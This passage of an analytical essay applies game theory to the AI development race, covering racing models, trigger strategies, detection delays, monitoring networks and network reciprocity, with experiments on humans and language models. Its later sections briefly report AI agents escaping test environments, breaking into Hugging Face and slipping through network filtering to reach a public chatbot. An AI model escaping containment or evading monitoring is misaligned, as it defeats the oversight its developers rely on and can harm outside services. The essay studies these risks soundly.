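p > 1 − 1/(N × H × s).

When s is 1.5, the top of the dilemma zone rises from 0.78 for two developers to 0.88 for three, 0.92 for four and 0.94 for five, which is the number of American frontier labs counted above. The bottom stays at 0.33. One careless developer can take the prize from all the careful ones, and a larger group is more likely to contain one.

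This calculation assumes that every developer races against every other. Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, put the same game on networks, which a later section discusses.

An older model reaches a similar conclusion about the number of teams and a stranger one about information. In *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), each team has a random level of capability between 0 and μ and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works with a probability equal to the team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. When μ is large, winning depends more on capability than on skimping on safety. Enmity, e, measures how much a team minds a rival's success. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success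 is as bad for it as a disaster.

If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each chooses a safety level of μ/(e × n), capped at 1 (full safety), where n is the number of teams. If every team knows everyone's capability, the most capable team wins, but it has to cut its safety level to its lead divided by e, the point at which overtaking is no longer worthwhile for the runner-up. A team that leads by 0.3 at full enmity therefore runs a 70% risk of disaster, and a tie at the top reduces safety to zero.

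The formulas give these probabilities of disaster for μ = 2 and e = 1:

| Teams | No team knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Each knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Risk rises with the number of teams in each column and with the teams' knowledge in each row, though the last two columns barely differ for five teams. Neither pattern always holds. When teams know only their own capability, weak teams cut corners and strong ones don't, so adding teams can lower the risk by making a weak winner less likely. At μ = 6 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 2.1% to 0.5%. Full information can also be safer than private information when capability matters little and enmity is low.

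This is not an argument against evaluators inside the labs, because the harmful information here is about capability, which labs already reveal to one another through their releases and test scores. An evaluator would do the harm that Armstrong and colleagues describe by revealing, for example, that a rival was two weeks behind. Reports only on whether the rival was keeping its safety promises would supply something this model leaves out, since its teams choose once and cannot make their caution depend on anyone else's.

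Reducing enmity is a more hopeful approach, because labs that could accept a rival's success would have less reason to take risks to prevent it. With μ = 2 and five teams that don't know their own or each other's capability, halving enmity (e) from 1 to 0.5 lowers the risk of disaster from 60% to 20%.

### Racing towards a shared disaster

In the cases discussed so far, a disaster takes away developers' winnings or leaves them with nothing to show for the race. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that even the threat of a larger disaster, one that would ruin winner and loser alike, doesn't make them slow down.

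Let V be the value of a powerful AI system, π the probability that it is safe, D the damage each player suffers if it isn't, and I the cost of deploying it. If the winner takes everything, a player expects:

- from deploying first: πV − (1 − π)D − I
- from letting its rival deploy first: −(1 − π)D

The damage D appears in both lines, so it cancels. The player deploys first whenever πV is greater than I, however large D is.

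When π = 0.8, V = 30, D = 100 and I = 10, deploying first is worth −6 and coming second is worth −20, so the player deploys even though it expects a loss. If D is 1,000, deploying first is worth −186 and coming second is worth −200, so deploying first is still better by 14. Tan calls the range of V in which players deploy at an expected loss the "suicide region". It runs from 12.5 to 37.5 when D is 100 and from 12.5 to 262.5 when D is 1,000, so a worse catastrophe makes the region larger.

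If a player also thinks it is more careful than its rival, the danger gives it a reason to hurry. Suppose it believes its own system would be safe with probability 0.8 and its rival's with probability 0.7. With D at 100, coming second is now worth −30, and the player would deploy a system of any value above zero to get in first. Tan calls this extra incentive a "saviour premium" and cites Amodei, Musk and Altman as leaders who have justified competing on these grounds. The premium grows with D, so those who fear AI most may have the strongest reason to race.

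The arithmetic is right, but it compares deploying first only with coming second. If the rival would also hold back, waiting is worth 0, which is better than −6. The result therefore depends on the assumption that the rival will deploy if the player doesn't. Tan acknowledges this and contrasts the model with one by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which the players choose before the race begins. In that model, mutual restraint becomes stable once the expected damage outweighs the advantage of moving first, as in a stag hunt.

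Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that no actor is certain to race, and that each is much less likely to race if its opponent holds back, since racing can convince an opponent that it has to race too. A lab or government that treats its rival's acceleration as inevitable may therefore cause it. The belief can be dangerous even if it is false. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that officials who find it unacceptable to lag behind a rival could come to tolerate a double-digit percentage risk of losing control of AI.

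Tan also predicts that a limited disaster, or "warning shot", will not slow the race, because the winner still takes everything. The Hugging Face break-in was a small disaster of this kind, and in the following weeks several labs' leaders called for slower development. But they were calling for an agreement to slow down, and a delay of a few weeks is a weak test of a model about the final, decisive deployment.

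Sharing the prize would weaken the incentive to deploy first. In the example, if the loser received a quarter of the value, a player would deploy first only when V exceeded 25 instead of 12.5. If the two players split the value equally, neither would have any reason to deploy first.

### People in the race

These models assume that players respond to risk in a calculated way. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han tested whether people do. They recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished, and paired them as rival technology companies. As in the race game above, each company earned 1 per round if both were safe and 2 if both were unsafe. If only one was unsafe, it earned 2.4 and the other earned 0.6. A safe choice moved a company forward by 1 step and an unsafe choice by 1.5 steps.

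A race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player in front won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied split them. The winner, but not the losers, then risked losing everything. The probability of this was a preset maximum (10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group) multiplied by the share of rounds in which the winner had been unsafe.

| Maximum risk | Players analysed | Unsafe choices from round 2 |
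|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 64.0% |
| 60% | 105 | 55.8% |
| 90% | 136 | 56.4% |

Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would be more careful at 90% than at 60%. They found essentially no difference (an effect of 0.03 standard deviations). People's appetite for risk, measured beforehand with a choice among gambles, did not predict their choices either. The 10% group was less careful than the other two by about a third of a standard deviation, but the researchers added that group later, and 69% of it was South African, compared with 23% of the 60% group. Nationality did not predict unsafe choices in their analysis, which makes that imbalance less worrying.

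People took surprisingly many risks when the maximum risk was 90%. In a nine-round race, two players who were always unsafe could expect about 7 points each, against 59 each if both were always safe. But a single unsafe choice was enough to beat a rival who was always safe, and it carried a risk of only 10%. A player who made one could expect about 99 points, or 103 if the maximum was 60%. The two groups therefore had almost the same incentive to make one unsafe choice, which may be why they behaved alike.

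The rival's previous choice was a better predictor of people's choices. In one analysis, the odds of an unsafe choice were 2.4 times as high after the rival had been unsafe. This looks like retaliation, although the researchers had not planned the test in advance. A separate analysis accounted for how careless each pair was overall. In that analysis, among players who had been safe in the previous round, the odds were only 1.3 times as high after the rival had been unsafe, and the result was just short of statistical significance (p = 0.057). Some of the apparent retaliation may therefore come from differences between pairs.

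The evidence for the title's claim about falling behind is weaker still. When both players had been safe in the previous round, each step a player was ahead lowered their odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter. That estimate is barely significant (p = 0.048), and it loses significance (p = 0.11) if the analysis omits the player's first-round choice. When the player had just been unsafe and the rival safe, a lead was instead associated with slightly higher odds of an unsafe choice. The experiment therefore gives only modest support to the idea that fear of falling behind motivates labs, though the motive is plausible.

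### Language models and larger races

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up that Fernández Domingos and Han also worked on, compared seven language models playing the same game with the human players over the first five rounds. The models' share of unsafe choices ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, compared with 56% for humans. Claude Opus 5 responded to risk far more sharply than people did, choosing the unsafe option in nearly every round when the maximum risk was 10% and almost never when it was 90%.

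Pham and colleagues also ran 180 races among three, four or five companies, using two of OpenAI's small models:

| Companies | GPT-5-nano, unsafe choices | GPT-5.4-nano, unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16.2% | 83.7% |
| 4 | 26.8% | 87.0% |
| 5 | 21.9% | 84.0% |

The race game predicts more carelessness as the number of companies grows, but neither model shows a steady rise. This is poor evidence against the prediction, because there were only ten races for each combination of model, risk and group size. Adding companies also changed the payoffs. The companies split 4 units per round however many there were, while precautions cost each of them 1. If all were safe, each earned 0.33 per round in a group of three, nothing in a group of four and −0.2 in a group of five. A fixed cost of safety takes a larger share of each company's income when more companies split a fixed market. This may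 matter for real labs too, but it is a different effect from having more rivals to beat.

GPT-5-nano made unsafe choices more often when it was behind, as the fear of falling behind would suggest: 33% of the time when last, compared with 20% when leading or tied for the lead. When its instructions described the company's leader as more willing to take risks, it was instead unsafe more often when leading or tied than when last. These descriptions affected choices much more than position did. Changing the description from the most cautious to the boldest raised the rate of unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model.

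It is also unclear how well the models understood the race. Pham and colleagues tested a different, smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, and found that it recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out how a round changed the state of the race only 22% of the time. The results are better evidence of how particular models respond to particular prompts than of how companies compete.

Neither experiment tests what happens when a disaster hurts everyone, since only a winner could lose its earnings. Both therefore leave out Tan's mechanism and the most important reason for labs to care about each other's safety. The players also could not talk, sign an agreement or call in an inspector, but they could see exactly how far ahead their rival was and whether it had been careful. Real labs can talk, within the limits of antitrust law, but find it hard to see how careful their rivals are.

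## Restraint through repeated play and fast detection

A lab that cuts corners may end up worse off if its rivals later do the same. Game theorists call a plan built on this threat a trigger strategy. A player cooperates until it learns that another has defected, and then stops cooperating. Under the harshest version, the grim trigger, it never cooperates again.

If we treat the ranks in the first section's prisoner's dilemma as amounts, each lab gets 3 per round if both wait, 2 if both hurry, and 4 if it hurries while the other waits. Suppose the labs play every month, and each values next month's payoff at δ times this month's. If one lab starts hurrying, and its rival notices after k months (the detection delay) and then hurries forever, the first lab averages 4 − 2δ^k, compared with 3 for waiting. Waiting is therefore better when δ^k is above 1/2. If δ is 0.9, a breach is worthwhile if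 it stays hidden for seven months, but not for six.

### Two firms and a moving safety threshold

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when such threats can hold two AI companies to a safe pace without government help. Each firm chooses a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing) at every moment, and its capability is the total of its past speeds. A safety threshold, the highest capability that current safety work can handle, rises at a fixed speed g below 1. There is no danger as long as neither firm is above the threshold. Once either firm passes it, a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits can strike at any moment, at a rate λ called the hazard. A hazard of 0.9 means a 59% chance of disaster within one unit of time.

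| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| α | Rate at which a firm's profit grows with its own capability | 2 |
| β | Rate at which its profit shrinks as its rival's capability grows | 1 |
| r | Rate at which firms discount future profits | 3 |
| g | Speed of safety progress | 0.5 |
| λ | Hazard when the leading firm is above the threshold | Varies |

Both firms start level with each other and with the threshold, and each earns profits at a rate of 1. If both pace, moving at speed g, their profits grow at g(α − β) = 0.5 and they run no risk. Each firm's future profits are worth 1/(r − g(α − β)) = 0.4. If both race, their profits grow twice as fast, but the hazard λ may cut them off, so each firm's future profits are worth 1/(r − (α − β) + λ) = 1/(2 + λ).

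Fudenberg and Koh's first theorem divides the possible hazards into three regions. The cutoffs are (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, which are 0.5 and 1 in the example.

| Hazard | What can last | Both pace | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Racing only | 0.4 | 0.435 at λ = 0.3 |
| 0.5 to 1 | Racing or pacing | 0.4 | 0.345 at λ = 0.9 |
| Above 1 | Pacing only | 0.4 | 0.286 at λ = 1.5 |

Below the lower cutoff, the firms are in a deadlock like the one in the first section. Each firm prefers a race, so the threat of one doesn't deter it. A firm that races also gets at least the racing payoff whatever its rival does, because the rival can't go faster than speed 1 and overtake it.

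Between the cutoffs, the game resembles a stag hunt. At a hazard of 0.9 both firms prefer pacing, but each will race if it expects the other to. A grim trigger can keep them pacing. Both move at speed g, and if either departs from it, they race forever. If each firm sees a breach immediately, the race starts at once, and the firm that broke the pace gets 0.345 instead of 0.4.

The upper cutoff contains α instead of α − β because a firm that slows down alone gives up its own growth while its rival keeps advancing. Above that cutoff, a firm in the lead gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does. This applies only to the leader because the danger depends only on the most capable firm's position. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples from the middle region, a leader slows until its rival catches up, then finds that the rival won't stop racing. The leader earns 0.3396, about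 1.5% less than the 0.3448 it would have earned by racing all along. That loss is much smaller than the careful developer's loss in the previous section's winner-takes-all race.

These results assume a constant hazard. When the hazard grows with distance above the threshold, Fudenberg and Koh replace it with the constant hazard that would give endless racing the same value. They also show that faster safety progress makes pacing easier to sustain, as does greater patience if the hazard grows as the race goes on.

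### How long a breach can stay hidden

Labs train models and use them internally before they release them. Fudenberg and Koh represent this with a delay, L, during which a new model is invisible to the rival and neither earns money nor creates risk. A firm that breaks the agreed pace can race for that long before its rival responds, and by then it has a lead of (1 − g)L. Its payoff from the breach is

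B(L) = ∫₀ to L of e^(−(r − α + βg + λ)s) ds + e^(β(1 − g)L) × ∫ L to ∞ of e^(−(r − α + β + λ)s) ds.

The first integral covers the time when the rival is still pacing. The second covers the race that follows, and the factor in front of it is the benefit of the lead, which the rival never closes. With the example's numbers, this simplifies to

B(L) = 1/(1.5 + λ) − e^(−(1.5 + λ)L) × (1/(1.5 + λ) − 1/(2 + λ)).

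Pacing survives as long as B(L) is no more than 0.4. At a hazard of 0.9, B(L) is about 0.417 − 0.072 × e^(−2.4L), which rises from 0.345 at L = 0 to 0.4 when L is about 0.61. At a hazard of 0.6, B(L) starts at 0.385 and reaches 0.4 when L is only 0.09.

| Hazard | Breach seen at once | Breach never seen | Longest delay that pacing survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.385 | 0.476 | 0.09 |
| 0.7 | 0.370 | 0.455 | 0.20 |
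| 0.8 | 0.357 | 0.435 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.345 | 0.417 | 0.61 |
| 1.0 | 0.333 | 0.400 | No limit |

If detection takes longer than the maximum tolerable delay, a firm does better by racing even if it is sure its rival will pace, so slow detection turns a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. Detection must be fastest when the danger is moderate. Lowering the hazard from 0.9 to 0.6 shortens the tolerable delay to about a seventh of its length. If two labs disagree about the danger, the less worried lab needs closer monitoring.

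These delays do not translate reliably into months, because a unit of time is however long a racing firm takes to multiply its profit by 7.4 while its rival stands still, and nobody has measured that for real labs. The firms in the example are also extremely impatient, valuing a dollar one unit away at five cents. If r were 2 instead of 3, pacing at a hazard of 0.9 would survive a delay of 0.98 instead of 0.61.

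### Waiting for the other to stop

Rivals may also be slow to notice restraint. In *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), each firm races until it stops for good, and its rival learns of the stop after a random delay. During that delay, the firm that stopped loses ground and is still exposed to a disaster that its rival might cause. In the paper's numerical example, the race can continue forever if news takes more than 15 units of time on average to arrive. If news arrives faster, the race always ends eventually, although each firm would rather be the second to stop.

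Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that a firm may be facing a rival that will never stop. Faster news now helps a firm that is willing to stop first, because a reasonable rival will follow sooner. But it undermines a plan to stop together on an agreed date, because each firm loses little by racing until it has proof that the other has stopped. Suppose each firm thinks there is an 8% chance that the other is reasonable. Stopping together can work if news takes more than about 2.3 units of time on average, and stopping first can work if it takes less than about 0.56. Between those values, neither approach works and the firms race until a disaster occurs.

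This is a weak argument for keeping labs from learning what their rivals are doing. In the example, faster news does this damage only if each firm thinks the chance that its rival is reasonable is between about 7% and 12%, and executives who trusted each other that little would be unlikely to agree on a date.

In *Import AI 468*, Clark (2026) takes the paper's main lesson to be that avoiding death depends on firms' ability to trust each other, which he sums up as "trust, but verify". Verification matters as much as trust, because if news takes longer than 15 units to arrive, no amount of trust makes it worthwhile to stop first.

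### How news travels among six labs

With more than two labs, some may learn of a breach long before others. Wolitzky (2012), in *Cooperation with Network Monitoring*, studies players who repeatedly choose how much to contribute to a public good and see only their neighbours' contributions. He proves that grim triggers sustain the highest contributions that players can rely on regardless of what they know about who observes whom. More complicated strategies that include rewards can do better in special cases, but in his example they raise one player's contribution only from 0.25 to 0.2505.

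Nobody in this model sends messages. A lab that sees its neighbour stop contributing stops too, its other neighbours notice, and the breakdown spreads by one tie per round. A lab that considers a breach therefore has to weigh the help it will lose from every other lab, though it loses the help of distant labs later. On a fixed network, the most that lab i will contribute is

x_i = the sum over every other lab j of δ^d × f(x_j),

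where d is the number of ties on the shortest path between the two labs and f(x_j) is the benefit of lab j's contribution to lab i.

Suppose six labs are all tied to one another, form a ring, or form a star in which five outer labs deal only with a hub. In the table, δ is 0.5, so each step halves the weight of the punishment, and f is the square root of the contribution.

| Network | Ties | When the other five learn of a breach | Sum of δ^d | Contribution sustained |
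|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 15 | All after 1 step | 2.5 | 6.25 |
| Ring | 6 | 2 after 1 step, 2 after 2, 1 after 3 | 1.625 | 2.64 |
| Star, breach by the hub | 5 | All after 1 step | 2.5 | 4.05 |
| Star, breach by an outer lab | 5 | 1 after 1 step, 4 after 2 | 1.5 | 2.63 |

The complete network sustains more than twice as much cooperation as the ring, and its level of 6.25 per lab is also the best for the six labs as a group. The star has one tie fewer than the ring but sustains slightly more cooperation in total (17.2 against 15.8) because every other lab watches the hub. Wolitzky (2014) later corrected an error in the proof, but the original proof still holds when every player benefits from every other player's contributions, as here.

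The shape of the network matters less when each step is quick. If δ is 0.9, the ring's sum of δ^d is 8% below the complete network's, compared with 35% when δ is 0.5. Nava similarly notes in a survey of repeated games on networks that the structure is usually irrelevant to enforcing cooperation when players interact often enough.

Adding a tie never lowers the contribution that any lab can sustain, but a lab may still gain by cutting one. A lab that is harder to watch can get away with contributing less while still benefiting from most of what the others do. Wolitzky finds that this temptation exists when everyone benefits from each contribution, but not when only neighbours do. Much of the benefit of safety work reaches every lab, so a lab could sincerely want its rivals inspected and still resist inspection itself.

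Wolitzky also finds that larger groups sustain higher individual contributions to a pure public good, because a lab that defects loses the help of more partners. The winner-take-all race game in the previous section gave the opposite result. Which effect is stronger among labs depends on how much of the market the winner can keep.

### Evaluators and unreleased models

An evaluator with staff inside several labs could serve as the hub of a star network without taking part in the race. It could tell the other labs about a breach directly, so they would not have to infer it from a neighbour's retaliation. Every lab would then be two steps from every other, and the news could spread without any lab cutting back on safety.

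METR has already held a similar position. According to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*, it worked with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic to study newly trained models inside the companies. But it was studying whether the models could start operating on their own without their makers' knowledge, which is a different job from checking how fast each company was moving.

Amodei wants embedded evaluators to verify that a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine training processes as well as finished models. He calls this the key step for verifying any promise about pace and compares it to banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees. The comparison is generous to the labs, because bank supervisors answer to a regulator with legal powers, whereas Anthropic invited its evaluators in.

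Fudenberg and Koh also suggest embedded evaluators to shorten the delay between internal progress and public knowledge. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra gives a rough idea of how long that delay can be. OpenAI determined on August 7, 2026, that Astra might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's safety rules, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026). It told the public on August 18. It released the model on September 3, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). A rival that relied on releases would have learned of the finding at least 27 days late, and one that read OpenAI's statement would have learned of it 11 days late. An evaluator inside the company could have reported it the same day, if its contract allowed that.

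The theory probably understates the problem, because it assumes that hidden models do no harm and have no use until release. But the models that broke into Hugging Face were still inside a test environment. Labs also use internal models to build the next generation, so a hidden lead may grow faster than (1 − g)L.

A trigger strategy requires only a report that a lab has exceeded the agreed pace, so evaluators would not have to reveal which lab is ahead. The previous section gave reasons to avoid that disclosure.

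### The pauses and the dropped promise

OpenAI slowed down twice in 2026. The July break-in also reached four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). After the break-in, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. When it announced the pause on August 18, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Smaller training runs continued. OpenAI wrote that its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", and that monitoring used computing power equal to about 20% of that used by the activity it monitored.

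The second pause followed an incident on September 20, when an AI agent in a test environment got through a gap in the network filtering and reached a public chatbot. 吕 reported that OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm within 15 minutes and alerted staff three minutes later. The company stopped training its newest models, evaluating them, and running them with tools, but ChatGPT and its other public services were unaffected. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), this pause ended on October 1.

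Neither pause looks much like a move in a trigger strategy. In its August statement, OpenAI gave the break-in and Astra's hacking ability as its reasons and did not mention what rivals were doing. A company that thought its own models were dangerous enough would slow down regardless of what its rivals did, as a leader does above the upper cutoff. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expressed a similar belief in a post quoted by Axios, writing that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer. But OpenAI could also have paused just to repair its test environments and avoid more lawsuits and embarrassment.

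The timing also made it hard for rivals to match OpenAI's pauses. OpenAI described its two-week August pause in the past tense. It announced the September pause five days after the incident, although its staff had known about the incident within 20 minutes. Anthropic restricted some of its training that summer and moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability work. 吕 described this as a response to Anthropic's discovery that its own models had escaped from test environments three times, so it was probably not an attempt to match OpenAI's restraint.

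Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause in February 2026. *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (The Next Web, 2026) reported that the statement's organisers cited that decision in November. The same month, Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

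A promise to pause regardless of what rivals do gives them no reason to slow down, since they lose nothing by racing. A lab that expects its rivals to race, and thinks the hazard is below the upper cutoff, has good reason to drop such a promise. Anthropic's decision fits that reasoning, but it also fits ordinary commercial pressure or a change of mind about whether pauses are useful. Amodei's remaining promise corresponds to hazards above the upper cutoff, where the danger alone justifies slowing down. Rivals can't easily check it, because it depends on what Anthropic's leaders believe.

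A conditional promise would do more to restrain others. For example, Anthropic could promise to keep to a stated pace as long as evaluators reported that OpenAI and Google were doing the same. Showing that labs already behave this way would require a case in which a lab slowed down because a rival had, or sped up because a rival had broken an agreed pace. The second kind of case was not possible in the summer of 2026, because the labs had not agreed on a pace.

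### More than two firms, and safety that someone has to pay for

Fudenberg and Koh's model has only two firms. In their July paper, they note that the argument for stopping extends to any number of firms if each sees immediately when another stops, but the results about hidden models cover only two. Since the danger depends on the most capable firm, a single lab outside the arrangement could put everyone at risk. Five American labs might monitor one another perfectly and still face a Chinese competitor that they could not observe and that had made no commitments to them.

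The firms in the model also know exactly where the safety threshold is. Real labs don't, so one might start an endless race over an honest disagreement about where it lies. Wolitzky acknowledges a similar weakness in grim triggers, under which one lapse eventually destroys all cooperation. A milder threat would help cooperation survive mistakes but would deter less cheating. The grim threat is itself doubtful if both firms would gain by forgiving a breach and returning to the old pace, since a firm that expected forgiveness would have less to fear from cheating.

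Even successful threats don't necessarily produce the safest outcome. Fudenberg and Koh show that if two firms are patient enough, both can earn more by taking turns at risky development than by pacing.

The most important assumption may be that nobody chooses how fast safety progresses. Labs fund much of the research that raises the threshold, and each can leave that expense to the others. Racing could also speed up safety work somewhat, since OpenAI expects its models to do most of its security work soon. The speed of safety progress strongly affects whether restraint lasts. At a hazard of 0.6, raising g from 0.5 to 0.6 increases the longest delay that pacing survives from 0.09 to 0.28. A lab that sped up safety research and shared the results would therefore make both its own promises and its rivals' easier to rely on.

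## Network reciprocity: when local contact protects cooperators

In Wolitzky's model, where labs deter breaches by watching one another, a complete network sustains more cooperation than a ring. In evolutionary models, the ring tends to sustain more. Players in these models make no threats and copy neighbours who are doing well, so cooperation can survive if cooperators mostly have other cooperators as neighbours. Biologists call this network reciprocity.

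Theorists usually study network reciprocity with the donation game, a form of prisoner's dilemma. For each neighbour, a cooperator bears a cost c to provide a larger benefit b. A defector gives nothing but still receives b from every neighbour that cooperates. If b is 3 and c is 1, two cooperators get 2 each, two defectors get nothing, and a defector that meets a cooperator gets 3 while the cooperator loses 1. A lab that tells its partners how a model fooled a safety test is a cooperator if its partners gain more from the warning than the lab loses by sharing it.

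### Clusters and their edges

Nowak and May (1992), in *Evolutionary games and spatial chaos*, put simulated players on a grid. In each round, every player played a prisoner's dilemma with its neighbours and then adopted the behaviour of the highest earner among them and itself.

Suppose each player on a grid has four neighbours. A cooperator earns 7 from each cooperating neighbour, a defector earns 10 from each cooperating neighbour, and neither earns anything from a defector. A lone cooperator among defectors earns 0 while its neighbours each earn 10, so it switches to defecting. But in a two-by-two block of cooperators, each member has two cooperating neighbours and earns 14. A defector next to the block has only one cooperating neighbour and earns 10, so it copies the cooperators and the block grows.

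Defectors can spread too. A lone defector surrounded by cooperators earns 40, while a cooperator whose neighbours all cooperate earns 28, so the defector's neighbours copy it. For a range of payoffs in Nowak and May's simulations, cooperators and defectors kept displacing each other and neither disappeared, whereas defection takes over in a well-mixed population playing the same game.

Every player, including a cooperator on the edge of the cluster, would still earn more in the next round by defecting. Cooperation spreads because players copy the strategies of neighbours who earned more, without considering what they would earn by switching.

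### Benefit, cost and the number of neighbours

Ohtsuki, Hauert, Lieberman and Nowak (2006), in *A simple rule for the evolution of cooperation on graphs and social networks*, worked out how large the benefit has to be. In their main model, a randomly chosen player gives up its behaviour and copies one of its neighbours, and it is slightly more likely to copy a neighbour with a higher payoff. Biologists call this death-birth updating, because they picture the player dying and a neighbour's offspring taking its place. Cooperation does better than defection if

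b/c > k,

where k is the number of neighbours each player has.

A long ring in which each player has two neighbours shows why. Where a block of cooperators meets a block of defectors, only the two players at the boundary can change their behaviour, because everyone else behaves the same way as both of their neighbours.

If the defector at the boundary reconsiders, it can copy the cooperator beside it, which earns b − 2c, or the defector on its other side, which earns 0. If the cooperator at the boundary reconsiders, it can copy a cooperator that earns 2b − 2c or a defector that earns b. In both cases the cooperating neighbour earns b − 2c more than the defecting one. The block of cooperators therefore tends to grow if b/c is above 2, the number of neighbours each player has.

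With more neighbours, the calculation depends on how alike neighbours are. Let r be the correlation between two neighbours' behaviour, which is 0 if they are no more alike than strangers and 1 if they always match. When a player copies one of its k neighbours at random, it copies any particular neighbour with probability 1/k and then matches it exactly. Otherwise it copies somebody two steps away from that neighbour, and the correlation over two steps is about r². So

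r = 1/k + ((k − 1)/k) × r²,

which gives r = 1/(k − 1) when k is 3 or more.

A cooperator and a defector that are both neighbours of the player reconsidering its strategy each have k − 1 other neighbours. On average, the cooperator has (k − 1) × r = 1 more cooperator among them than the defector does. It therefore receives b more but loses kc by cooperating, so it earns more than the defector only if b > kc. Extra ties raise the cost of cooperating, but the cooperator still has, on average, only one more cooperating neighbour than the defector.

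The derivation assumes weak selection, meaning that payoffs only slightly affect who copies whom. Otherwise payoffs would change how alike neighbours are, and r would no longer follow from random copying. It also assumes a population much larger than k, so that two players rarely meet again by an indirect route. Finally, it assumes that players copy their neighbours in the way described, and the result is sensitive to this copying rule.

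Birth-death updating instead picks a player from the whole population, with a slightly higher chance for those who earn more, and copies that player's behaviour to a random neighbour. On the ring, the boundary moves only when the cooperator at the edge replaces the defector beside it, or the reverse. The cooperator earns b − 2c and the defector earns b, so defection has the advantage however large b is.

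If players also count their own payoff when choosing whom to copy, cooperation survives but needs a larger benefit. The threshold rises to k + 2, according to the summary in *Replicator equation on networks with degree regular communities*.

Death-birth updating resembles a lab dropping a practice and adopting a partner's, while birth-death updating resembles a profitable lab taking a neighbour's customers and staff. Because both happen, b/c > k would be an unreliable rule for labs even if there were thousands of them.

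### Six players instead of thousands

With only a few players, each cooperator's neighbours are a large share of its competition. On a ring of six, the boundary argument works properly only when three players cooperate. It doesn't when there is a lone cooperator, which has nobody to help it, or a lone defector, which receives help from both neighbours.

The table gives the cooperators' advantage at each stage, which is how much more likely they are to gain a member than to lose one. The unit of advantage is the small weight players give to payoffs.

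| Cooperators on a ring of six | Advantage |
|---|---|
| 1 | −c |
| 2 | b/2 − 2c |
| 3 | b − 2c |
| 4 | b/2 − 2c |
| 5 | −c |

The advantages add up to 2b − 8c, so a lone cooperator is more likely to convert five defectors than a lone defector is to convert five cooperators only if b/c is above 4. On a ring of a thousand, almost every stage looks like the middle row, so the threshold falls to nearly 2.

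For any network in which all N players have k neighbours, the threshold under death-birth updating is

(b/c)* = (N − 2)/(N/k − 2).

| Six labs | k | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Ring | 2 | 4 |
| Three neighbours each | 3 | None, because the denominator is 0 |
| Four neighbours each | 4 | −8 |
| Complete network | 5 | −5 |

If the threshold is negative, no benefit is large enough to give cooperation the advantage. In a complete network, a lab that helps everyone else is helping only its competitors. It loses c while they gain, so it always falls behind, and the others copy whoever is ahead.

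Harming rivals at some loss to oneself, which biologists call spite, can succeed for the same reason. In the complete network of six, a lab that gives up 1 unit of its own payoff to do more than 5 units of damage in total, spread over its five rivals, ends up ahead of them.

The formula gives a positive threshold only if each player has ties to fewer than N/2 others. The White House accord's meetings bring together all five American frontier labs, and a complete network of five has a threshold of −4. A ring of five would need a ratio above 6, and a ring of four has no finite threshold. Network reciprocity therefore offers almost no support for cooperation in such a small, well-connected group.

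Wolitzky's result is the opposite because his players care how much they earn rather than whether they earn more than their neighbours, and they stop contributing when others stop. In the donation game, a cooperator keeps helping defectors until the cooperator happens to copy one.

Sharing safety findings doesn't quite fit the donation game, because a lab incurs most of the cost once, however many partners read the result. If C is that single cost, then the cost per partner, c, is C/k, and in a large population the rule b/c > k becomes b > C. The finding has to be worth more to one partner than it costs the lab that shares it, and extra partners no longer make cooperation harder. With only six labs, however, extra partners still make cooperation harder. In a ring, where each lab has two partners, the finding has to be worth more than 2C to each partner, and if each lab has three or more partners,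 no value is enough.

### Networks of any shape

Real networks are rarely so regular. *Evolutionary dynamics on any population structure* (Allen, Lippner and colleagues, 2016) gives the threshold for any network, including those in which some ties are stronger than others.

Their method traces behaviour backwards. If OpenAI copied a practice from Google, which had copied it from Anthropic, OpenAI's practice has a line of descent that leads to Anthropic. Two players' lines of descent eventually meet at a common source. The longer they take to meet, the more time the two players spend behaving differently. Let t₁, t₂ and t₃ be the average meeting times for players at the two ends of a random walk of one, two or three steps along the network. The threshold is

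(b/c)* = t₂/(t₃ − t₁),

provided that t₃ is greater than t₁.

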